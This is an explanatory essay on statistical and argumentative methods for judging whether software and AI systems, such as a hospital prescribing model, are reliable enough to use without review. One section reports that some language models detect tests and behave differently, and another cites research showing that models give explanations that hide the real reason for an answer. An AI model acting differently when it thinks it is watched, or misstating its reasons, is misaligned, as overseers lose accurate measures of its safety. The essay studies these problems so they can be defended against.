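Driverless cars illustrate how much more testing is needed when failures are rare. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, though driverless fleets have since covered far more.

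Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the rate were only 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion miles. Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, while human driving has been getting safer.

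The hospital's comparison with its doctors is easier because serious errors are more common per prescription than deaths are per mile. In the earlier example, doctors make five serious errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the system makes two. The hospital could show at 95% confidence that the system is better than the doctors by checking about 24,000 of the system's prescriptions and finding no more than six serious errors. A system that makes two errors per 10,000 would pass this test about 80% of the time. If the system made four errors per 10,000 instead of two, the hospital would need to check around 250,000 prescriptions. In either case, it would also have to check doctors' prescriptions to measure their error rate.

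One shortcut is to count less serious failures, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock find that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million without a crash would be enough for the rate of reported crashes. But a car that has fewer minor crashes than people do might still have more fatal ones. A hospital that counted small dosing errors would likewise need evidence that a system with few small errors also has few large ones.

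### How far cheap computing has moved the limits

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument and found that its basic message still held. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, beyond which nobody could prove software reliable. They had set no such limit, because what testers can show depends on the system, the money available and the confidence required.

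Small programs can now be tested far more than in the past. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million. Ashmore ran 320 tests a second on each core of an ordinary computer, so one core could finish 4.61 million tests in about four hours.

Most of that time went on checking the answers. Without the checks, the software could run around a million cases a second. Littlewood and Strigini's review makes the related point that once testing is easy, the most important doubts are whether the test equipment works and whether it judges the answers correctly. Someone who runs ten times as many tests on the wrong patients, or with a faulty way of judging the answers, may become more confident without learning anything more.

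### Whether each case is a separate trial

The zero-failure rule treats 30,000 prescriptions as 30,000 independent trials. Suppose they come from 5,000 patients who each renew the same drug six times. If the system handles one patient's renewal correctly in January, it will probably do so in February as well, so the later renewals add little evidence. In the worst case, the hospital has only about 5,000 independent trials, which support an upper limit on the error rate of roughly one in 1,700.

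Software can also carry information over from one case to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works correctly 65,535 times and then fails, because its counter can go no higher and returns to zero. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that testers must define a trial, including its starting state, and clear the program's memory before each one. If the prescribing system keeps notes from earlier conversations, the hospital should either clear them between patients or test the system with the notes it would have in use.

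### Whether the test cases resemble real ones

A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. Ladkin imagines a company that sells fair coins and tests them indoors in summer, during business hours. A customer wants to toss one in a windy beer garden on a winter evening. The time of day makes no difference to a coin, but the wind might, so the company can promise the same result only in the conditions it tested.

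With software, it is harder to know which conditions matter. Ladkin recounts an experiment in which researchers jammed satellite navigation signals around a ship in the North Sea and the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use those signals, but one small component did. A prescribing system could similarly depend on something nobody listed, such as the way one ward abbreviates drug names.

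A model already used in hospitals has performed worse on patients than its maker reported. Epic, a company that makes electronic health records, sells a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers commonly rate such models by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than one without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported results between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

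Outside tests of this first version produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that knew only the top score could not have known where in that range the score for its own patients would fall.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version that trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement. Performance still varied a good deal between institutions, and staff received many alerts, a large share of them for patients without sepsis. The study recommends that every hospital adopting the model test it locally.

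The same advice applies to the prescribing board. If the maker offers 30,000 clean cases from elsewhere, the hospital can use them as direct evidence about patients like those, but it still needs its own sample to check whether its patients are similar. Local training makes that sample more important, because two hospitals that buy the same product may be running different models.

### Whether the system stays the same

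The calculation also requires that nobody change the system during the test. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in the same time, with its developers fixing the cause after each failure. Neither has a known fault at the end, but only the first has 10,000 hours of failure-free operation, and the second is likely to have more undiscovered faults.

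A hospital checking 2,000 prescriptions a month would need 15 months to test one version of a model, and a maker that updates its model every few months may have replaced that version by then. The board could ask the maker to freeze the version. It could also have experts agree on answers to a fixed set of old cases, then run every new version on them, which takes little time once the answers are settled. But if the maker sees those cases and adjusts the model to fit them, good results on them no longer show how well it would do with new patients.

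### Whether anyone can tell when it fails

If the pharmacist misses some serious errors, her results make the system look safer than it is. Suppose she notices 80% of them. Then finding no errors in 30,000 prescriptions provides only as much evidence as 24,000 checked perfectly, and she needs to check about 37,500 to support the claim. If she notices half, she needs to check 60,000. The hospital can estimate the share she misses by secretly adding prescriptions with known errors and counting how many she finds, while making sure none of them reaches a patient.

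Engineers use the same method. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which three people, each using a different method, looked for 48 errors that the organisers had planted in designs for car software. All three found all 48, and one tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool and so had an interest in the result, but the extra error shows that even the people who design a test may not know all the right answers.

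In medicine, experts may also disagree about what the right answer is. Doctors have more than one definition of sepsis, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines how well the second version of Epic's sepsis model performs under several of them. Epic trained the model to predict sepsis under one international definition, so a hospital that uses another would count different cases as misses. Results also depend on whether researchers score each prediction or each patient. The model makes repeated predictions during a patient's stay, but many researchers score each patient only once, for instance by the highest prediction. A model could do well on that measure even if its warning came too late to help.

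### Systems that behave differently in tests

An AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use, a problem the coin company does not have. Researchers have recently found that some language models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some then behave differently, typically by following their instructions or safety rules more closely. The effect varies between models and kinds of test, and nobody has shown that it changes how a system chooses drug doses. It is still a reason for caution, because a larger test does not correct for it. If a system makes fewer errors in tests than on the wards, 3 million test cases would only measure the wrong error rate more precisely than 30,000 would.

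An AI system can behave differently in tests than in use without being deceptive. Test cases are often tidier than real ones, with complete records and one clear question, and a model may respond to that difference. Conventional software has also behaved differently in tests, sometimes by design. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

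The hospital can reduce the problem by testing the system on live patient cases, through the same software that staff would use, while doctors still make the real decisions. The hospital should also remove any mention of a trial or a reviewing doctor from the system's instructions. Otherwise it would be approving the system for unsupervised use based on how it behaves when told it is supervised.

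### The objection that software does not fail at random

Engineers disagree about whether to use this kind of calculation for software. An annex to the IEC 61508 standard lists how many failure-free uses or hours each safety level requires. The strictest level requires 3 billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not accept failure rates of this kind.

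Daniels and Tudor agree with the aircraft standard. Metal parts fail through wear or corrosion at a rate engineers can measure, but a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. They argue that a program's chance of success therefore varies from run to run, and that treating it as constant makes people overconfident. For example, a program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run perfectly for about four years before failing on 29 February 2020.

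Ladkin replies that this example shows a badly designed test. The date is one of the program's inputs, and the tester had never tried a leap day, so the record gave no grounds for confidence that the program would work on one. The randomness comes from the inputs, not from the program. A prescribing system might always give the same wrong answer for a certain rare combination of drugs, but the hospital cannot predict when a patient taking that combination will arrive, so it can sensibly speak of an error rate over many patients.

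In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) agree that testing cannot establish the failure rates aircraft require, but object to rejecting it for all other systems. For example, the computer system that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail up to once in every 1,000 times it was needed, partly because the reactor had a separate hard-wired backup. Engineers eventually showed by statistical testing that it met this requirement.

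Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on better specifications and on mathematical proof, backed by testing, that a program meets its specification. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to the aircraft standard failed to meet its specification. Littlewood and Strigini respond that this is a statistical argument made without the numbers, and that a good record after decades of flying does not show how much confidence in a new aircraft was justified before it flew. The record also excludes accidents caused by dangerous specifications. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that the software met its specification in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

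The reply is right about the hospital's claim, because testing can readily demonstrate an error rate of one in 10,000. Daniels and Tudor are still right that people easily misuse the figures, and Ladkin agrees that nobody should apply a number from the standard's table to a program without further work. So when the pharmacist reports 30,000 prescriptions without a serious error, she should also state which version she tested, how many different patients there were, which wards they came from, and how many of the planted errors she found.

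## Deciding what design, past use and explanation can add

Checking 30,000 prescriptions would take the hospital 15 months, and the maker would like to shorten the wait. It offers the board its design documents, a record of use at other hospitals, a certificate of compliance with a recognised safety standard, and a written reason beside every prescription. This information is partial because none of it measures how often the system errs with the hospital's own patients. The board member thinks it is enough, but the engineer asks how many fewer prescriptions the pharmacist would have to check as a result.

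### Trading belief for tests

Experts can sometimes answer the engineer with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. They first state how confident the evidence allows them to be in one limited claim about the system. They then assume the worst about everything the claim leaves open, and revise this assessment as test results come in.

Suppose experts have studied the design and are justified in being 90% sure that the system has no fault that could cause a serious error. The other 10% covers every way they could be wrong, and the method places all of it at a failure probability just above the board's limit, *p*. A system without such a fault is certain to get through *n* prescriptions with no serious error. A system just above the limit gets through them with a chance of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean prescriptions, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence that the system meets the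 limit of at least

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

With *p* at one in 10,000, this formula reaches 95% after about 7,500 prescriptions, compared with 30,000 for testing alone. The pharmacist could finish in under four months. The 95% here is how sure the experts should be that this particular system meets the limit, whereas in the zero-failure rule it means that a system at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time.

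The experts' doubt is placed close to the limit because a system just over the limit is much harder to tell from a good one than a system that errs once in 100 prescriptions. The system that errs once in 100 would be far more dangerous, but it would soon make a mistake that the pharmacist could see. If the experts placed their 10% doubt at one in 100, just 75 prescriptions without a mistake would raise their confidence to 95%.

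In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn that an assumption can look pessimistic and still produce unjustified optimism. An assessor who treats every failure probability as equally likely for a faulty system assumes that such a system will fail half the time on average, so a few successes make the system being assessed seem fault-free. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out that the most cautious assumption also depends on the question. An assessor who has found the most cautious assumption for estimating the error rate can't reuse it to predict the chance of an error-free year.

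The saving depends heavily on how sure the experts are at the start:

| Experts' belief that the system has no relevant fault | Clean prescriptions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

Experts who think a fault is as likely as not save the pharmacist almost no work, and more sceptical experts give her extra work. Experts who start out 95% confident that there is no fault would let the board approve the system without any testing, so the board needs to check carefully how they arrived at that figure.

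The same pattern appears with driverless cars. Testing alone requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that, with the method, assessors who are 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people need only 69 million such miles, while those who are 10% sure need 476 million.

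A 90% belief cuts the required testing to about a quarter, whatever the limit on the failure rate. For a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, that still leaves about 750 million hours of testing, so an aircraft's safety case has to rest almost entirely on the belief.

### Where the 90% comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can simply supply the number. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert studies comparatively few products and rarely finds out how often the good ones fail.

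One alternative is to rely on the maker's history. If its earlier products did similar jobs, came from the same process and proved to have no serious faults, the next one probably has none either. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) uses the operating experience of earlier systems in this way. This approach needs a long record. By the zero-failure rule, 29 products in a row would have to be free of serious faults to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the maker's products are, and few companies have built that many prescribing systems. Even long service without trouble doesn't prove that a product has no faults, because some faults may never have been triggered.

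Experts can also follow a formal procedure, such as saying how surprised they would be by particular failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such procedures make the judgement easier to inspect and less prone to bias, but do not identify a single correct figure. If the hospital's experts could reasonably defend either 80% or 90%, the board should plan for 15,600 prescriptions rather than 7,500.

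The board also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If the experts reached 90% partly because the system did well on the maker's 5,000 test cases, the 90% already reflects those cases, so the board can't also subtract them from the 7,500.

The formula also treats the prescriptions as independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the initial evidence is weak, a cautious assessor may even have to become less confident as successes accumulate. A good system would produce a long run of successes, but a mediocre one could too if the cases were so alike that success on one made success on the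 next almost certain. The board should therefore collect its evidence about the design before the trial and include varied patients in the trial.

### Why "no fault" rarely fits a learned model

The pharmacist has already found one serious error in 2,000 prescriptions, so nobody can claim that the version she tested has no relevant fault. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that a single failure invalidates this kind of argument, and consider that an advantage. When a product with a reputation for being faultless fails, engineers normally withdraw it, find the fault and correct it. The corrected version is a new product and needs a new argument.

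The claim would be doubtful for a learned model even without that error. Engineers can check a conventional program against a specification of what it should do, so it is clear what being free of faults means. A learned model instead uses a limited number of examples to approximate a pattern that nobody has written down. Salako and Muhammad (2026) therefore assume that software that recognises hazards for a driverless car always has some chance of error. They cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six sets of images, which found persistent errors.

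The experts can make a weaker claim without adding much testing. If they are 90% sure that the system makes at most one serious error in 100,000 prescriptions, the hospital needs about 8,300 prescriptions without a serious error instead of 7,500. If they can only say one in 20,000, it needs about 14,900. However, Zhao and colleagues show that a cautious assessor can then never claim a lower error rate than the one the experts believed in, no matter how much error-free testing the hospital does.

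The weaker claim allows for an occasional error, but in the worst case one error still reduces confidence to zero permanently. Unless the experts can rule out a perfect system, a cautious assessor has to consider that their 90% confidence might all be confidence that the system is perfect, which one error disproves. To prevent this, the experts have to justify a minimum error rate that no real system could beat. Even then, an error greatly increases the testing required. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after one death, showing a rate of about four deaths per billion miles would take 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely.

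The kind of error also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should. Suppose experts set a minimum for the two errors combined, and the monitor then brakes once without reason. A cautious assessor must allow that a good monitor would almost never make that error, so confidence again drops to zero permanently. If the experts can justify a separate minimum for each kind of error, more testing can restore confidence. Someone who recorded only "one failure" would miss this problem and could be dangerously optimistic. The pharmacist should therefore record whether an error was an overdose, a wrong drug or a missed interaction.

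### Adding a part simple enough to be faultless

Engineers can also claim faultlessness only for a small program that checks the complicated one. According to Littlewood's *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996), only extremely simple systems with extremely simple requirements are plausible candidates for being completely correct. The hospital could add a checker that compares each dose with the maximum listed in a table for the patient's weight and kidney function and blocks any dose above it.

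*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to calculate the benefit. Suppose the AI system orders a dangerous overdose once in 2,000 prescriptions, and experts are justified in being 95% sure that the checker has no fault. Even if a faulty checker blocked nothing, the chance that the system orders an overdose on a given prescription and the checker misses it would be at most 5% of one in 2,000, or one in 40,000.

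Two AI models may fail on the same difficult patients, so multiplying their error rates is a mistake. This calculation instead multiplies the AI system's error rate by the chance that the checker has any fault. A checker without faults works for every patient, so it doesn't matter which patients the AI system gets wrong.

The assessor still has to add the chance of something that defeats both programs, such as a wrong weight in the patient's record. In Britain's nuclear industry, nobody may claim a chance of such a shared failure below one in 100,000 per operating hour. The one-in-40,000 figure also describes the experts' uncertainty, not a rate that the hospital would observe. If the checker has a fault, overdoses could reach patients as often as once in 2,000 prescriptions. The checker also would not catch a safe dose of the wrong drug.

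### What past use proves

The maker's record at other hospitals raises an issue engineers have argued about for years. The IEC 61508 standard allows a company to qualify an existing component as "proven in use", and its Annex D gives guidance on how much failure-free operation this takes. To claim with 99% confidence that software fails at most once in 100,000 hours, the standard's least demanding level, a company needs nearly 500,000 hours without a failure. A hundred copies running day and night would reach that total in about seven months.

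*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach* sets out three conditions for counting those hours. Every copy must have run exactly the same version, the operating conditions and mix of inputs must match the intended use, and the company must have detected every failure. These conditions are so strict that the guidance hardly ever applies to software. An assessor can't relax them slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because programs contain many points where a tiny difference in the input produces completely different behaviour.

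Many people who work with the standard are unhappy with it. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call Annex D's information "sparse and sometimes misleading". *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports that Germany's national committee considered the criteria inappropriate. Most participants in the discussion doubted that companies would have good enough data even for the second-lowest safety level. The annex recommends its approach particularly for operating systems and compilers. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, took that recommendation as a clear sign that the annex needed revising. An operating system receives different inputs on almost every machine, so its record on one machine is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. A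 third edition of the standard revises the annex and adds explanations and examples. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting.

Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes studying a claim about past use for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors because the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. To judge that claim, the regulator would need to know how many versions had run in that time, whether the older plants had sent the software the same signals as the new ones would, and who would have noticed a failure.

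The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, met none of the three conditions. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reused software from two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, and trusted it partly because it had been in use for years. The earlier models had hardware interlocks, independent devices that stop the beam when the settings are dangerous. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

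In a 1993 investigation of the accidents, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that the Therac-20 had contained one of the same software faults. When operators triggered it, the interlocks blew a fuse and nobody was hurt, so the fault seemed only a nuisance. The Therac-20's good record depended on both its software and its interlocks, but the maker removed the interlocks from the newer machine. The maker's safety analysis also left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

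The hospital's month without harm to patients has the same weakness. A doctor signed every prescription, so the month is evidence about the system and the doctors together. The board is now considering removing the doctors, just as the maker of the Therac-25 removed the interlocks. If doctors also checked the prescriptions at other hospitals, records from those hospitals are useful only if they show what the system wrote before anyone corrected it.

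Suppose another hospital did keep such records and counted 7,500 prescriptions without a serious error. Suppose also that experts had been 90% sure beforehand that the system would make at most one serious error per million prescriptions there. The board can work out how much of this evidence it can use with a formula that Zhao and colleagues developed for cars moving to a new city. If the experts are certain that the system will do at least as well with the board's patients, the board's hospital needs no further testing to reach 95% confidence. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 2,100 prescriptions of its own without a serious error, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 19,300.

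The last figure is larger than the 7,500 the hospital would need if the experts held their original 90% belief about its own patients. In the worst case, their 20% doubt covers a system that is almost perfect at the first hospital and just over the limit at the second, which no number of successes at the first could rule out. The same calculation applies when the maker replaces one version with another, so the claim that "the new version should be at least as good" adds very little unless someone can show it is true.

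### What standards and proofs cover

A certificate of compliance with a safety standard describes how the maker worked. For aircraft software, DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, 69 for the next level, 62 for the third and 26 for the fourth. Much of the work is examining requirements and code, and checking that each piece of code traces back to a requirement. None of this measures how often the program fails, so it is not obvious why meeting 71 objectives instead of 69 should justify expecting a lower failure rate.

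Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that the objectives raise the chance that the software has no faults at all. If that chance is *P*, and a faulty program fails with probability *q* on each use, the chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If *P* is 99%, the chance that the software never causes a catastrophe is at least 99%, even if the fleet makes hundreds of millions of flights. Confidence based on testing alone falls much faster as use grows. After 30,000 clean prescriptions, the hospital still had only about a 23% chance of an error-free year.

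This may explain how aviation has such a good record even though nobody can test for the failure rates it requires. However, the explanation depends on *P*, for which there is little hard evidence. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail from a particular kind of mistake, and comparing the answers with service records. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what compliance implied about a system's dependability. The board should treat the maker's certificate as a reason to think that faults are less likely, but should not assume that anyone knows how much less. The certificate may be even weaker evidence about the model itself, because the model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace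 each of them to a requirement.

Unlike testing, a formal proof can cover every possible input. It could show, for example, that the dose checker never passes a dose above the maximum in its table, but not that the maximums are medically right. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach* lists other ways a proof can mislead. The proof software may contain an error, the engineers may have misunderstood what the system was for, or the specification may contradict itself or leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, experts can only guess how much a proof should raise their confidence.

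Formal proof has long taken too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some of these proofs, which should reduce the work required.

If a separate program checks every step of a proof, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Anyone relying on the proof still needs to know which statement it establishes, because a program can be free of memory errors and still calculate the wrong dose.

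Proofs that are easier to produce help the hospital most with the software around the model, such as the dose checker and the code that reads a patient's weight from the record. Nobody can prove that the model always prescribes correctly, because nobody can write down the correct prescription for every possible patient. Engineers can prove narrower properties of some neural networks, such as that a very small change in the input never changes the answer. If someone records which proofs turn out to have missed a problem, experts may get the figures that Littlewood and Strigini wanted.

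### Whether anyone must understand the system

Finally, the maker offers a written reason beside each prescription. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that a system's accuracy, tested for a specific task, matters more than anyone's ability to explain it. London disagrees with people who think that nobody should use a medical system unless someone can explain how it reaches its decisions. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still do not know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Medicine has also adopted treatments that made good theoretical sense but turned out to be useless or harmful.

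This argument supports the engineer on the board more than it supports the maker. Doctors came to accept aspirin through experience and trials in patients, and it remains the same molecule from year to year. A model can change with the next update, and it may respond to details unrelated to the patient's body. An opaque system might deserve the same acceptance as lithium, but only after it has been tested as carefully as a drug.

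Juan Manuel Durán has developed a general theory of this kind, called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if no one can see how the system works internally. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes three kinds of evidence for reliability: the system's technical performance, including its accuracy and the quality of its testing; how well it incorporates established science; and how well it withstands debate among researchers.

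Their example of the third is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The debate improved how the result was used, without anyone examining the system's internal workings.

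Durán and Pozzi also describe weaknesses in the theory. Under it, a process is reliable if it gives valuable results more often than not, so a system can still count as reliable after telling a cancer patient that she is healthy. That standard is far too weak for a hospital, but a numerical limit on serious errors fixes this. The harder problem they raise is that assessors rarely have all the relevant evidence and can give too much weight to the few indicators they do have. The experts who arrive at 90% after seeing only what the maker chose to show them could make the same mistake.

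Durán and Pozzi also find problems with the demand for transparency. Researchers often explain a complicated model with a second program, but then someone has to show that the second program describes the first accurately. If a third program does that, its accuracy has to be shown too. Knowing which features led to an answer also does not show that the answer is right. Durán and Pozzi mention a model that reportedly sorted photographs of criminals from photographs of other people with 95% accuracy. A researcher could show that the model relied on the curve of the mouth without having any reason to believe that mouths reveal criminality.

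The best case for explanation is that it can expose mistakes that don't show up in the test data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model used readable rules, and one of them linked asthma to a lower risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could read, and the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern.

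More test cases from the same records would not have revealed the danger, since the prediction matched the records. London can answer that these records were the wrong test, because they described patients who had received the care that the model would have taken away. That is correct, but somebody has to notice that the test is wrong, and in this case a readable rule led people to notice. Explanation therefore adds least where the test closely matches the planned use and most where the records come from a different way of working. The prescribing system's maker probably trained it on records of the second kind, from prescriptions that doctors had written and checked.

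In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On that view, an explanation supports a doctor's trust in an AI system only if it gives the doctor good reason to monitor the system less. They doubt that it does, because the explanation does not make the system more accurate and reading it is itself a way of monitoring. They add that people should not prefer an explainable model with limited testing to an opaque one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

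An explanation can, however, support a patient's trust in the doctor and the AI system working together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a skin specialist who disagrees with an AI system about a possible cancer. The specialist hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate than most doctors with the same experience. A picture then shows that the system relied mainly on parts of the image far from the mark on the skin, so the specialist sensibly ignores its answer. If explanations help doctors catch such mistakes, patients have more reason to trust the doctor and the system together.

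The printed reasons are therefore much less useful under the plan the board is considering, because that plan removes the doctor who would read them. They could still help the pharmacist when she reviews a sample.

Researchers can test whether doctors catch mistakes in this way. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Without the model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added pictures showing what the biased model had relied on, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two results could have been due to chance. The pictures often highlighted irrelevant features, much like the one in Ferrario and Loi's example, but the clinicians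 mostly failed to make use of the pictures.

An AI system's written explanation may not give the real reason for its decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions. Their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. A prescribing system could likewise print a sound medical reason for a dose that it had chosen because of something else in the patient's record.

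Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying a model's internal workings directly. This is difficult partly because an artificial neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features respond to a single concept that a person can recognise.

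Researchers can know what a feature responds to without knowing how features combine to produce a dose. A sparse autoencoder also reproduces the model's activity only approximately, so Durán and Pozzi's worry about programs that explain other programs applies to it. The hospital could not use such features to estimate the system's error rate, but it could use them to find new things to test. If researchers found that a feature that responds to the name of a ward also influences the dose, the pharmacist could give the system the same patient records with different ward names and count how often the prescriptions changed.

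## Assembling the evidence into an argument and looking for its gaps

Suppose the maker has corrected the fault behind the serious error the pharmacist found, and has released version 4.3. The pharmacist has now checked 30,000 of its prescriptions without finding a serious error, and she caught every error the hospital planted to test her. The board also has a safety certificate, a proof that the dose checker never passes a dose above the maximum in its table, and a folder of design documents. Nobody has yet written down why this evidence should justify cancelling the doctors' reviews. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that the board can see where the evidence falls short.

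### How an assurance case fits together

Safety rules used to specify exactly what manufacturers had to do, such as drilling the rivet holes in a boiler rather than punching them. In the 1970s a British government committee objected that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. Britain responded by requiring companies to assess their own risks, choose their own precautions and explain in a safety case why those precautions were enough (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). The approach later spread to offshore oil rigs, railways and military equipment in Britain, and to some medical devices in the United States.

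*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. The top claim states what the maker wants to show. The argument breaks it into subclaims and gives a reason why the top claim should hold if they do. Engineers break down each subclaim in the same way until they reach statements that evidence can support directly. They usually draw the result as a diagram in either Claims-Argument-Evidence notation, which puts more emphasis on the written reason for each step, or Goal Structuring Notation, which puts more on the overall structure.

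For the hospital, the top claim could be that the system, working without doctors' signatures, will make at most one seriously harmful error per 10,000 prescriptions. Call a patient "eligible" if she meets the conditions in the board's claim, such as having had a kidney test in the past six months. A small case might then look like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Version 4.3 makes at most one seriously harmful error per 10,000 prescriptions for eligible patients | The pharmacist checked 30,000 prescriptions, found no serious error and caught all the planted ones |
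| The system prescribes only for eligible patients and sends everyone else to a doctor | It refused all 500 test records that had no kidney result |
| The wards run version 4.3 | A daily log shows the version number |

The top claim follows from the three subclaims. If the wards run the version that the pharmacist tested, the system prescribes only for the kind of patient she tested it on, and it stays within the limit for those patients, then it will stay within the limit on the wards.

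The evidence for the second subclaim does not support it. The kidney result field was empty in all 500 test records, so the test report, though accurate, shows only that the system refuses such records. On the wards, a result is more often old than missing. When a patient transfers from another hospital, the records software marks the imported results with that day's date, so the system would treat a two-year-old result as new and prescribe.

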